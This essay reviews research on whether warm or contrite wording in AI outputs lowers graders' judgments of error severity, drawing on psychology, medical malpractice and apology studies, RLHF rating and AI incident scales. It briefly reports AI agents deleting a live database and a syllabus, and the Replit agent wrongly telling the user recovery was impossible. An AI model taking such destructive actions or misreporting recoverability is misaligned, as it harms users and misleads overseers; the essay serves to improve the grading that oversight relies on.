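# How warm and apologetic language in AI outputs biases human judgments of error severity

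## What a judgment of error severity contains

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes, and developers use judgments of how bad those mistakes are to train models and decide which failures to fix. The person or program judging a mistake usually sees it inside a message with an affective tone, an emotional colouring distinct from the facts the message states. Some messages show warmth, which is wording that signals friendliness, care or goodwill toward the reader. Others show contrition, which is expressed regret for an error, with or without acceptance of responsibility. Research on persuasion, medicine, law and customer service, along with newer work on language models, bears on whether such wording changes an error's perceived severity, meaning how bad people judge it to be, counting the harm it did or risked. Much of this evidence is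 indirect, so this section first explains what a severity judgment consists of.

### Two hundred deleted records

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can operate software as well as write text, to remove duplicate entries from its customer database. The agent sets its filter too broadly and deletes 200 records that were not duplicates. It then sends one of four versions of a report to the employee who assigned the job.

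| Version | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Flat | The cleanup deleted 200 customer records that were not duplicates. |
| Warm | Thank you for being so patient with this cleanup! It deleted 200 customer records that were not duplicates. It's always a pleasure to help you and your team. |
| Contrite | I am so sorry. The cleanup deleted 200 customer records that were not duplicates. I deeply regret this, and you deserved better. |
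| Contrite, with instructions | The contrite text, and then: The records are in the recycle bin and will stay there for 15 days. Open it, select everything deleted today at 14:10 and press Restore. |

The deletion is the same in all four versions, and the flat, warm and contrite ones give the reader the same facts about it. The contrite version deliberately omits "this was my fault" because that would be a claim about what caused the loss, which a grader could reasonably take into account.

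The example is invented, but real cases resemble it. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible* quoted the agent's message: "This was a catastrophic failure on my part." In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, who recovered them through Dropbox. Claude's message was also full of regret.

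### From noticing to scoring

A grader who reads one of these reports has several things to do, and probably does most of them at once.

The grader has to notice the error, which is easy in the flat version. In the warm version, the deletion appears between two pleasantries, and someone skimming might take it for routine news. When the error is a false statement in an otherwise good answer, nothing in the answer marks it as false.

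Then comes an estimate of harm. How many records are gone, does the company have copies, and what does it lose in the meantime?

Blame is how far the grader holds the agent responsible, as distinct from how much harm resulted. Psychologists have studied it mostly in people judging other people. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* summarises theories in which an observer detects a bad outcome that violates a norm, then asks whether the agent caused it, and then whether the agent intended it. *Moral judgment as information processing* reviews the psychologist Fiery Cushman's model, which separates wrongness from blame. In this model, judgments of wrongness depend on what the agent believed and wanted, while judgments of blame also depend on the harm that followed, which is why courts punish murder more heavily than attempted murder. The model includes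 no effect of blame on judgments of harm, so it gives a reader who forgives the agent no reason to think that fewer records are missing.

Inferences about character also matter. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* notes that judges and juries often punish repeat offenders more harshly than first-time offenders for equivalent crimes. Tone is an obvious place to look for signs of character, though it is much less clear whether a language model has a character in the relevant sense.

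The grader may also predict whether the error will recur, and good evidence for that prediction is about the system. Fortune (2025) reported that after the Replit incident, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that keeps the agent away from live code. Each of these changes makes a repeat less likely. An agent's promise to be more careful is much weaker evidence, especially if the next session starts with the same model and permissions.

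Last, the grader turns all this into a number or a label. A simple formula keeps track of the parts:

*recorded severity = chance of noticing × (weighted harm + weighted blame)*

This formula is a way to keep track of the parts of a severity judgment, not an established model. It gives an average over many graders, where a grader who doesn't notice the error scores it zero. The weights represent how much harm and blame count in graders' judgments. Expected recurrence has no separate term because severity includes harm risked, so a likely repeat already raises the harm term.

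Suppose, as an invented example, that graders rate the harm of the flat version at 6 out of 10 and the blame at 5, weight them 0.8 and 0.2, and notice the error nine times in ten. The recorded severity is 0.9 × (4.8 + 1.0), or about 5.2. If contrition cuts blame to 2 and changes nothing else, severity falls to about 4.7. If warmth instead lowers the chance of noticing the error to 0.8 and leaves harm and blame unchanged, severity falls to about 4.6. The averages are nearly the same, but graders blame the agent less in the first case and miss the error more often in the second, so a fix for one problem will do little for the other.

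### The tone effect

The tone effect is the change in a rating when the tone changes while the error and all useful information stay the same. For warmth:

*tone effect = R(error, information, warm) − R(error, information, neutral)*

Here R is the rating. On a severity scale, where higher means worse, a tone effect of −0.5 means that raters judged the error half a point less severe in the warm version. On a quality scale, where higher means better, the same leniency is a positive number. Researchers can study contrition by replacing the warm version with the contrite one.

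*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of rating that helps show what is wrong when a rating changes with tone. In the model, *V<sub>i</sub>* is the true severity of item *i*, which nobody can observe directly, and *f<sub>j</sub>(V<sub>i</sub>)* is that severity as rater *j* perceives it. The higher the perceived severity, the more likely the rater is to give a high score. Raters can differ in *f<sub>j</sub>*, since some have seen more harm than others or simply grade harshly, but severity is the function's only input. If tone also affects perceived severity, the function becomes *f<sub>j</sub>(V<sub>i</sub>, tone)*. Comparing one rater's scores for both versions removes much of the difference between harsh and lenient raters, because a harsh rater tends to grade both versions harshly.

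The definition requires a matched pair, two versions of one output that differ only in tone. The flat report forms such a pair with the warm report and with the contrite one, but not with the report that includes instructions. The flat report and the one with instructions may well receive different scores, but the difference would reflect information as well as tone. Isolating the effect of tone would require adding the same instructions to the flat report.

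### When a lower score is correct

Disclosure here means telling the reader what happened and what can still be done about it, and contrition means expressing regret. The two often appear in the same paragraph, which makes it easy to credit one with what the other contributes.

Many databases do not erase deleted records immediately. Salesforce's *Restoring Deleted Records* describes customer-management software that keeps them in a recycle bin for 15 days, during which a user can restore them, before deleting them permanently. If the company in the example runs a system like this, the 200 records are not yet lost. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that somebody thinks of the recycle bin in time. The expected permanent loss is then 80 records. Accurate instructions that raise the chance to 98 percent would reduce the expected loss to 4, while the version that only expresses regret would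 leave it at 80. These figures are again invented, but the instructions would reduce the actual harm, so a grader would be right to lower the severity score for that reason.

If the score covers only the deletion, it is reasonable to argue that the agent was equally careless in all four versions, so the version with instructions should score no lower than the rest. If the score covers the outcome of the whole episode, the instructions count. Either choice is defensible, but graders need to know which applies before they start.

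The disclosure also has to be prompt and accurate. The instructions in the example are worthless on day 16. The Replit agent was contrite, but it wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune reported that he then recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still save. Inaccurate information can also mislead people who grade the error later. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent. However sorry the agent had sounded, anyone who scored the incident from that entry would overestimate the harm.

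### Who grades AI failures

A large share of the grading happens during training, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest form of RLHF into four steps. First, people called raters rank alternative outputs of a model by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, if several raters ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the original model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Developers need raters because the qualities they want are easy for people to recognise but hard to write down as rules.

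Coyne asks what standing these judgments have, which affects whether a tone effect is a mistake. If a rater is giving evidence on a factual question, such as whether an output is harmful, then a score that shifts with friendliness is bad evidence. But a rater might instead have the authority, as a representative of the public, to help decide how a model should behave. A preference for friendly answers would then be legitimate. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, which would let a rater like the apology and still mark the deletion as serious.

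Red-teamers deliberately probe a model for weaknesses, often before release, and report how serious each one is so that developers know what to repair first. Incident reviewers assess failures that have already happened in the world. Volunteers and experts submit reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and reviewers classify them so that policymakers and researchers can follow trends. Under *CSETv0*, one of the database's classification schemes, two annotators classify every incident independently before a peer review.

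There are more failures than people can read, so automated graders do a growing share of this work. These graders are language models that score or compare the outputs of other models. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives the volume of reports and the time it takes to classify them carefully as the reasons for using automated graders.

### What the levels of a scale stand for

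Medicine has some of the clearest severity scales. The medication-error index of NCC MERP, an American council on preventing such errors, classifies errors by whether they reached the patient and how much harm they did. Its nine categories run from no error (A) through errors without harm (B to D) and errors with harm (E to H) to death (I). Other scales rate potential harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the potential harm of wrong treatment steps that an AI system might repeat, using a World Health Organization scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and death.

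The natural measure of a false statement's severity is how badly it would mislead someone. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A score of 0.5 means a careful reader would not be misled, 2 means a typical reader would rely on a substantively wrong claim, and 3 means the whole response depends on such a claim.

Scales for agents look at actions. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, proposes seven levels for agents that an attacker has tricked with hidden instructions:

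- L0: no harmful effect
- L1: an attempt that a control blocked
- L2: a reversible action affecting only the current user
- L3: an irreversible action affecting only the current user
- L4: an effect on another party or on shared data
- L5: an expansion of someone's access
- L6: a chain of harmful actions that grow worse

On this scale, deleting the records from a database that only one employee uses would be L2 if the employee can restore them and L3 if not. Deleting them from a database that the whole company shares would be L4 whether or not they can be restored, because the test for effects on others comes before the test for reversibility.

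Recoverability counts for more in some other schemes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has a language model score agent errors from 0 to 10 and places recoverable issues at 1.5 to 3. In the AI Incident Database's scheme, harm that is "easily remedied" is negligible, while a material effect on financial or property interests is moderate. But the same definitions cover harm that nearly occurred, so a strict reviewer could rate the restored records as highly as the lost ones. Microsoft ranks security flaws in AI systems by what an attacker could do with them. A flaw that exposes another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and important if the victim has to click. For harmful content, Microsoft sets no severity levels and decides only whether a report is in scope.

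None of these scales has a level for politeness or regret. Most also leave out blame, and the AI Incident Database records intent in a separate field. A grader using a scale that leaves out blame should set the formula's weight on blame to zero. An apology that makes the agent seem less culpable should then not change the score.

Actual ratings are much messier than the definitions. In the pilot for *ERRORQUAKE*, human ratings reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels. MIT had two experts rate ten incidents for ten types of harm, and their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. MIT attributes this partly to incomplete reports and differences in experience. Ten incidents is a small sample, but if experts differ this much over the same documents, a modest tone effect would be hard to detect in any single score.

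Automated graders' judgments of severity can also differ from those of humans. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed a single character in Chinese image descriptions so that each got a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour wrong. They varied the kind of error but not the tone. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, the 25 human participants scored descriptions with colour errors about 16 points lower than those with age errors, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored the two about the same.

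Some designers withhold the surrounding text from the grader. Owiredu-Ashley gave automated graders a plain list of the agent's actions and whether each succeeded. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that first summarises each incident, then rates its severity without the commentary from the original reports, which had contributed to misclassifications. The grader in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by contrast, receives the conversation history along with the actions, so it also reads any apology the agent wrote there.

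## How liking a speaker colours judgments of the speaker's mistakes

Psychologists have studied for about a century how liking someone affects the way people judge that person's qualities and work. Almost all of this research concerns human speakers, and little of it is about how serious a mistake was. Still, it offers four explanations of why a grader might judge the error less harshly after reading the warm report of the 200 deleted records than after reading the flat one. The explanations differ on which part of the judgment changes and whether a careful grader would avoid the effect.

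### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a good or bad impression of one trait influences judgments of unrelated traits. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that superiors' ratings of army officers on separate qualities, such as intelligence and physique, agreed more closely than seemed plausible. Saal (1980) describes halo as a rater's tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior.

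Correlated ratings don't prove that one judgment influenced another, because pleasant people might really be better looking on average. To test for such influence, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian with a fairly pronounced accent. Half the students saw him give warm answers, in which he welcomed class discussion and described assignments his students seemed to enjoy. The other half saw the same man give cold answers, in which he said he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

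The students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most of the warm group also rated his appearance and mannerisms as appealing, while most of the cold group rated them as irritating. About half the warm group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

To check whether the teacher had simply smiled more when playing the warm role, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both versions. A silent tape can't show whether his accent changed, so the accent result is a little less secure.

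Few of the students realized that their liking for the instructor had influenced their other ratings. Most of those the experimenters asked said it had not. Students who had seen the cold version tended to say that the influence ran the other way, and that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak kind, people use a general impression to fill in what they don't know. A grader who likes the database agent might assume that the company has a backup when the report doesn't mention one. In the strong kind, the impression changes people's judgment even when they have enough information to judge independently. The grader would know that no backup exists and still score the loss as less serious.

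The experiment supports the strong kind, but for judgments of taste. The students rated how appealing they found the instructor's accent, not how strong it was. A severity scale based on whether an action was reversible leaves less room for taste. An earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall, described by Nisbett and Wilson, is closer to grading errors because it involved flawed work. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had, and the difference was especially large when the essay was poor. However, Landy and Sigall varied the writer's looks, not her friendliness.

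### Likability as a shortcut

A reader who doesn't want to work through a message can judge whether it is right by who the speaker is. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, calls this heuristic processing and contrasts it with systematic processing, in which the reader examines the arguments. One heuristic is that people generally agree with people they like. Chaiken expected readers to rely on it when little depended on their being right.

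In Chaiken's first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should adopt trimesters. He first either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature, then gave two or six arguments. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while the others expected to discuss a different topic. Chaiken measured how far their opinions moved toward his on a 15-point scale.

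| | Likable administrator | Unlikable administrator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students expecting to discuss another topic | 2.59 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Students expecting to discuss his topic | 2.48 | 1.88 | 0.60 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, which fits Chaiken's theory. But the theory also requires the effect of likability to differ between the two levels of involvement, and that contrast was not significant (p = .25). If involvement did not change the effect of likability, a contrast at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

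Her second experiment, with 80 students at the University of Toronto, produced a clearer contrast. It compared a likable speaker who gave one argument with an unlikable speaker who gave five. When the proposal would take effect only years later, the likable speaker changed opinions more (4.68 points against 2.18). When it would take effect soon, the unlikable speaker changed them slightly more (3.73 against 2.78), but that difference was not significant. The interaction between personal relevance and type of speaker was significant. But the likable speaker always had fewer arguments, so the experiment can't show whether involved students ignored likability or just gave the extra arguments more weight. An experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, which Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion* summarises, found a similar pattern for a speaker's status. Students with little motivation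 to analyse the arguments were persuaded more by a Princeton professor than by a high school student, while motivated students were persuaded more by stronger arguments.

Chaiken measured agreement with a message, so her theory applies most directly to errors that are false statements. A hurried rater who likes an answer's tone may accept its claims and miss the mistake, which lowers the chance of noticing in the formula from the previous section. In the case of the deleted records, the agent admits the deletion, but the shortcut would still matter if the agent added that the loss was minor and the grader accepted that without checking.

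If this is the main mechanism, graders with more time and more at stake should be much less vulnerable, though they may not be immune. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe heuristic processing as relatively automatic and say it can occur even when people lack the motivation and ability to deliberate. They also note that people differ in how much they trust a given shortcut. A grader who has often seen friendly answers turn out to be wrong may give friendliness no credit.

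### Feelings as information

People sometimes judge an object partly by implicitly asking themselves, "How do I feel about this?", but the feeling may have come from something else. In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) look back on the two experiments they ran to test this idea in 1983.

The first experiment took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some students that the room made people feel tense and depressed, told others that it made people feel elated, and told a control group nothing about side effects. The students then wrote for about 25 minutes about a happy or sad event in their lives and rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. Those who wrote about sad events were generally less satisfied, but not if they had been told that the room was depressing and could blame it for their mood.

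In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town. Students reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" The original paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, reports 61 participants in the first experiment and 84 in the second, which are small samples by current standards.

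Later evidence is mixed. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, used data that followed people over time and found robust evidence that day-to-day weather affects reported life satisfaction. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments that put people in good or bad moods but changed their ratings of their work, health and personality little or not at all. Mood may affect answers to vague questions about life as a whole more than answers to questions about something familiar and specific.

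The theory predicts that the pleasant feeling left by "It's always a pleasure to help you and your team" makes the deletion of the records seem less bad. It also suggests a remedy: drawing the grader's attention to the source of the feeling. This may work less well than it did with the weather, for two reasons. First, the remedy worked only on bad moods in both experiments, and a warm message presumably creates a good one. Second, the weather obviously has nothing to do with a person's life as a whole, whereas the friendly wording is part of the message the grader is assessing. An instruction would therefore have to point out the wording and also state that it doesn't count.

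A pleasant feeling can also make a judgment less favourable. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* reviews an experiment in which people in a pleasant room rated their lives more favourably than people in an unpleasant one, but rated their own housing less favourably. Apparently, the pleasant room made their housing look worse by comparison. Similarly, a charming message might raise an answer's overall score while making its mistake stand out.

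### Warmth and competence

In *Universal Dimensions of Social Cognition* (2007), the psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick argue that people judge others mainly on warmth, which is whether someone means well, and competence, which is whether that person can carry out their intentions. They argue that people judge warmth first and give it more weight. Friendly wording is only one reason an observer may perceive someone as warm.

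The idea that warmth is special goes back to Solomon Asch's experiments of 1946. Asch gave people one of two lists of an imaginary person's traits, identical except that one included "warm" and the other "cold". Of those given the "warm" list, 91 percent thought the person generous, against 8 percent of those given the "cold" list. But warmth made little difference to whether they thought the person reliable (94 and 99 percent). Kelley (1950), in *The Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions of Persons*, took the fact that only some traits were affected as a sign that Asch had found something other than an ordinary halo effect, which should have raised ratings of every favourable trait.

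Reliability is close to what a grader of AI errors wants to know, so Asch's result gives some reason to expect that warmth won't affect that part of the judgment. However, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports an experiment in which people who had heard that a lecturer was warm rated him a more effective teacher than people who had heard that he was cold. Teaching depends partly on getting along with students, so this result may not apply to tasks such as deleting duplicate records.

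If warmth and competence are separate, warm wording should mainly affect blame. The grader would conclude that the agent meant well and hold it less responsible, but would not change the estimate of harm. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick also describe people who are seen as high on one dimension and low on the other. Many people, for instance, see the elderly as kind but not very capable. A warm agent that deletes the wrong records might make the same impression. A grader who thinks the agent is incapable may expect it to repeat the mistake, which could raise the severity score.

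### Where the predictions differ

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same grader. They can still lead to different results in an experiment:

| Explanation | What warm wording should change most | Would careful grading remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | Any rating, including harm | Not necessarily, since people don't notice the influence |
| Likability as a shortcut | The chance of noticing, and trust in the agent's own account of the harm | Largely |
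| Feelings as information | Overall scores, more than answers to specific questions | Only if the grader discounts the feeling |
| Warmth and competence | Blame | No, if the grader thinks good intentions should count |

The right-hand column matters most in practice, since the simplest response to a tone effect is to tell graders to be careful. Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the effect. *When emergency physicians meet patients displaying irritable behaviours* describes an experiment in which 134 experienced physicians each assessed four simulated patients. The researchers varied whether a patient was irritable or calm, and the physicians also saw health records and examination results. According to HealthDay's *Irritable patients make emergency medicine physicians more stressed*, the physicians considered irritable patients worse at describing their medical history and more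 likely to be exaggerating their pain.

The second of those judgments is about the severity of a patient's symptoms, not of a speaker's mistake. Some of the effect may be reasonable, since an irritable patient may give a worse history. It is harder to justify treating irritability as evidence of exaggerated pain, since pain makes people irritable. The patients were simulated, though, so a physician's misjudgment would not have harmed anyone.

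### Leniency toward liked employees

Managers rating their staff are doing something much closer to error grading than students rating an accent, because they have watched the person work and their ratings have consequences. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, warned that a judge who likes someone tends to rate that person high on all favourable abilities. Joel Lefkowitz reviewed the later research in 2000 and found that supervisors who liked a subordinate often gave more lenient ratings and were less inclined to punish poor performance. Not every study found this, and Lefkowitz cautioned that the leniency might not all be bias.

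Bias is hard to establish here because managers have good reasons to like people who do their jobs well. Suppose that liking *L* depends on real performance *P* and on charm *m*, which has nothing to do with performance:

*L = bP + m*

Suppose also that the manager's rating *R* reflects performance plus some favouritism, whose strength is *a*:

*R = P + aL*

The covariance between ratings and liking, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is then

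*Cov(R, L) = b·Var(P) + a·Var(L)*

where *Var* is the variance, or spread, of a quantity. A perfectly fair manager has *a* = 0, but the first term remains. Ratings and liking would still go together, because both follow performance. Sutton and colleagues made a similar argument in a 2013 meta-analysis, which found a strong correlation between liking and performance ratings and concluded that much of it may reflect how well people actually work.

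Measuring favouritism requires changing *m* while keeping *P* the same, as a matched pair does. This is difficult to arrange in an office, but researchers have come closer to it in medicine, using actors and written scenarios.

### A doctor's manner before something goes wrong

In an experiment by Lester and Smith (1993), 160 adults watched videotapes of a visit to a doctor. According to Managed Care's *Better Patient Communications Mean Lower Liability Exposure*, the complaint, diagnosis and treatment were the same in each version, and only the doctor's way of communicating differed. Viewers expressed stronger intentions to sue when the doctor communicated badly.

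Moore, Adler and Robertson (2000), in *Medical Malpractice*, varied the harm as well. They gave 104 obstetric patients scenarios that combined a good or bad physician's manner with a more or less severe outcome. A good manner raised their ratings of the physician's competence and lowered their intentions to sue both the physician and the hospital. A more severe outcome raised only their intentions to sue the hospital, with no detectable effect on their intentions to sue the physician.

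The competence ratings fit the halo effect better than a strict separation between warmth and competence. But a doctor who listens and explains is also practising better medicine, because patients often don't mention the symptom that matters unless someone lets them talk. Some of the rise in perceived competence may therefore come from a correct inference.

A later trial, described in MagMutual's *Vital Medical Skill* (2021), changed much less. It used simulated conversations between a physician and a patient about to go home. The two versions differed only by two brief statements of empathy, one acknowledging the patient's worry about the symptoms and the other the patient's attention to his or her health. Viewers then imagined that the physician had missed something and that the patient had lost work as a result. On a five-point scale of thoughts about suing, the 213 people who had heard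 the statements averaged 2.66, and the 208 who had not averaged 2.95. This is the closest of the three experiments to a matched pair, and the effect is real but small.

In all three experiments, the warmth came before the failure and included no apology for it. An intention to sue may also depend on blame, anger, the hope of compensation and the wish for an explanation, as well as on how bad the injury was. A patient who likes the doctor may think the injury just as bad and still not want to sue. So although the experiments are good evidence that manner affects what people want to do about a failure, they are weak evidence that it affects how severe people think the failure was.

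Evidence from real lawsuits is less clear. Levinson and colleagues (1997), in *Physician-patient communication*, recorded ten routine visits to each of 124 doctors in Oregon and Colorado. Some of the doctors had never faced a malpractice claim and others had faced at least two. Among the 59 primary care physicians, those without claims laughed and joked more, told patients more about what to expect, and spent longer with them, an average of 18.3 minutes compared with 15.0. Roter (2006), in *The Patient-Physician Relationship and its Implications for Malpractice Litigation*, reports that communication alone correctly classified 80 percent of these physicians as having claims or not, compared with about half by guessing.

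Warmth did not have this effect for the 65 surgeons. According to Relias Media's *Physician bedside manner linked to malpractice suit*, the researchers attributed this to patients expecting a surgeon to be a businesslike technical specialist. If so, the effect of warmth depends on what people want from the speaker, and it might be weaker for a database agent than for a chatbot someone talks to every evening.

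A second analysis of the same surgeons did find a difference. As Roter describes it, researchers took ten-second clips of the surgeons' speech and filtered them so that listeners could hear the tone but not the words. Surgeons who sounded more dominant were almost three times as likely to be in the group with claims. Those who sounded concerned or anxious were half as likely.

The filter removed the surgeons' words, so the study isolates the effect of tone unusually well. It doesn't show whether the tone or the claims came first, because the researchers made the recordings after the claims. Roter suggests that a lawsuit can change how a doctor behaves toward patients, since the doctor may start to see every patient as a possible opponent. Differences in the quality of care could also explain the link, though a review of Florida obstetricians' medical records found no such difference between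 those with many past claims and those with few.

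## What an apology changes: blame, expected repetition and perceived harm

An apology follows a failure and refers to it, unlike a doctor's pleasant manner beforehand, so it can change how people explain the failure as well as how much they like whoever caused it. Psychologists have tested this mainly with injuries, insults and broken promises between people, and have measured anger, forgiveness and punishment far more often than how serious the harm seems.

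### Admitting a fault and denying that it will last

Attribution theory concerns how people explain events. In the psychologist Bernard Weiner's influential version, people who see someone fail ask whether the cause was internal to that person or lay in the circumstances, whether the person could have controlled it, and whether it is stable, meaning likely to persist. They hold the person responsible and get angry if the person could have controlled the cause, and they expect the failure to happen again if the cause is stable.

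Suppose a human colleague had deleted the 200 customer records and written, "I ran the filter without checking it because I was rushing. I won't do that again." The colleague admits that the cause was internal and controllable but denies that it is stable. This gives the reader more reason to hold the colleague responsible but less reason to expect another deletion.

Learning that the colleague could easily have prevented the loss should, if anything, make the reader angrier. An experiment by Gregg Gold and Weiner suggests why the reader would instead be less angry after an apology. They gave people a description of an incident that ended either with or without an expression of remorse. Robbennolt (2003) reports in *Apologies and Legal Settlement* that people thought the remorseful wrongdoer had a better moral character and was less likely to do the same thing again. They also felt more sympathy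 and recommended less punishment. Gold and Weiner proposed that remorse makes the act look untypical of the person. The sociologist Erving Goffman had earlier described an apology as splitting the self into a part that deserves the blame and a part that sides with those assigning it. A reader can therefore hold the colleague fully responsible for the deletion without treating it as typical of the colleague's work.

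Whether an apology reduces blame is less clear. Scher and Darley (1997), in *How effective are the things people say to apologize?*, point out that an apology admits responsibility and might therefore increase blame. They cite four earlier studies, three of which found that an apology made no difference to blame. The fourth, *Children's reactions to apologies* (Darby and Schlenker, 1982), found that it reduced blame. Children were given stories about a child who caused harm and then did nothing or offered one of three increasingly elaborate apologies. The more elaborate the apology, the less they blamed and wanted to punish the wrongdoer. But the most elaborate version included an offer of help, which may explain part of the improvement.

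Lawyers seem to treat an apology mainly as an admission. Robbennolt (2024), in *Apologies, Remorse, and Amends*, reports that injured people tend to lower their settlement goals after an apology, while American lawyers evaluating an apology made to a client tend to raise theirs.

### Experiments on remorse

Tedeschi, Schwartz and colleagues (1978), in *The effects of post-transgression remorse on perceived aggression, attributions of intent*, described two boys who used a rope to trip a little girl. One boy then expressed either remorse or pleasure, while the other said nothing. When the boy who spoke was remorseful, people thought him less aggressive, less likely to have meant it and less likely to do it again, and they gave him a lighter punishment. The experimenters also varied whether the girl's injuries were slight or severe, which affected people's judgments too.

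The experiment compares a remorseful boy with one who enjoys hurting a girl. The second boy presumably looks much worse than one who says nothing, so his pleasure may account for much of the difference. The equivalent test for the database agent would compare the contrite report with a gleeful one, which would make contrition seem to have a larger effect than a comparison with the flat report would.

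People rated the silent boy as more aggressive when his companion was remorseful and less aggressive when his companion was pleased, although his own behaviour was the same. If graders compare two AI outputs side by side, an apologetic one might similarly make a neutral one look worse than it would on its own.

*Victim's Reactions to Apologies and Its Developmental Changes* (Tamura, 2009) describes an experiment by Ohbuchi, Kameda and Agarie (1989) in which participants experienced an actual failure. Each participant got a poor result on a task because of blunders by a partner who was secretly helping the experimenters. Participants who then received an apology behaved less aggressively toward the partner than those who did not. In their analysis, the experimenters attributed this to a better impression of the partner, milder feelings and a reduced desire for an apology, none of which requires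 the participant to think that the poor result mattered less.

Apologies in that research still helped when the harm was severe, but less than when it was minor. Robbennolt describes a similar result by Bennett and Earwaker. Their participants were more likely to reject the same apology when property damage was severe, and it reduced their anger less. If this pattern carries over to AI errors, an apology should change scores more for small and moderate errors than for severe ones.

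Scher and Darley tested which parts of an apology make it effective. Their 32 students read about Ralph, who had promised to phone a friend with information the friend needed for a job interview but forgot. Each student judged eight versions of what Ralph said when he finally called. The versions varied in whether he admitted responsibility, promised not to do it again and offered to make up for it. Half the students saw versions in which he also said he was sorry. Each component improved reactions to Ralph by roughly the same amount. According to Robbennolt, however, the largest improvement came between no apology and an apology with a single component. A brief expression of regret may therefore have most of the effect of a long apology.

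The students rated how much they blamed and condemned Ralph and how reliable and conscientious he seemed. They did not rate how much his friend had lost by going to the interview without the information.

### Full and partial apologies

American lawyers have often advised clients in civil cases not to apologise, because the other side may use an apology as evidence of fault. Several states responded with laws that exclude expressions of sympathy from evidence but still allow statements of fault. This distinction gave Robbennolt a practical reason to compare a full apology, which accepts responsibility, with a partial one, which expresses only sympathy.

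In her first study, university employees imagined that a neighbour on a bicycle had hit them and broken their arm, which needed surgery. The cyclist had been riding fast while reaching for a water bottle. In the partial apology, the cyclist said, "I am so sorry that you were hurt," and hoped the participant would feel better soon. In the full apology, the cyclist also said, "The accident was all my fault," and admitted going too fast without watching. Everyone then considered the same settlement offer, which covered their out-of-pocket costs. The study had 145 participants, but the main comparison had only about 20 in each group.

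| | No apology | Partial apology | Full apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept the offer | 52% | 35% | 73% |
| Unsure | 5% | 40% | 13–14% |
| Would reject the offer | 43% | 25% | 13–14% |
| Cyclist will be careful in future (1–5) | 3.50 | 3.30 | 4.18 |
| Cyclist was responsible (1–5) | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.50 |

The partial apology mostly made people unsure. The full apology reduced their anger, improved their view of the cyclist's character and made them expect more care in future. It did not make them think the cyclist was more responsible (last row), probably because the facts of the accident had already made his or her responsibility clear. An admission can raise perceived responsibility more when the reader doesn't yet know whose fault the accident was.

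The settlement percentages should be treated with caution. In a larger study of 361 people, Robbennolt also varied how serious the injury was and how strong the evidence against the cyclist was. She found no detectable effect of apologies on whether people would settle, though the full apology still improved opinions of the cyclist.

The partial apology sometimes backfired. When the injury was severe, but not when it was minor, people who received a partial apology held the cyclist more responsible than people who received none. When the evidence of fault was strong, they also expected the cyclist to be less careful in future than if the cyclist had apologised fully or not at all. Someone who is plainly at fault and expresses only sympathy may seem evasive. When the fault was ambiguous or the injury minor, people considered a partial apology more adequate than no apology.

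By this standard, the database agent's report is a partial apology, because it expresses contrition but doesn't admit an obvious fault. It is far from certain that readers react to agents as Robbennolt's participants reacted to the cyclist, but if they do, the report could fail to help the agent or even lead readers to rate the error as more severe. A contrite tone can therefore either lower or raise severity ratings.

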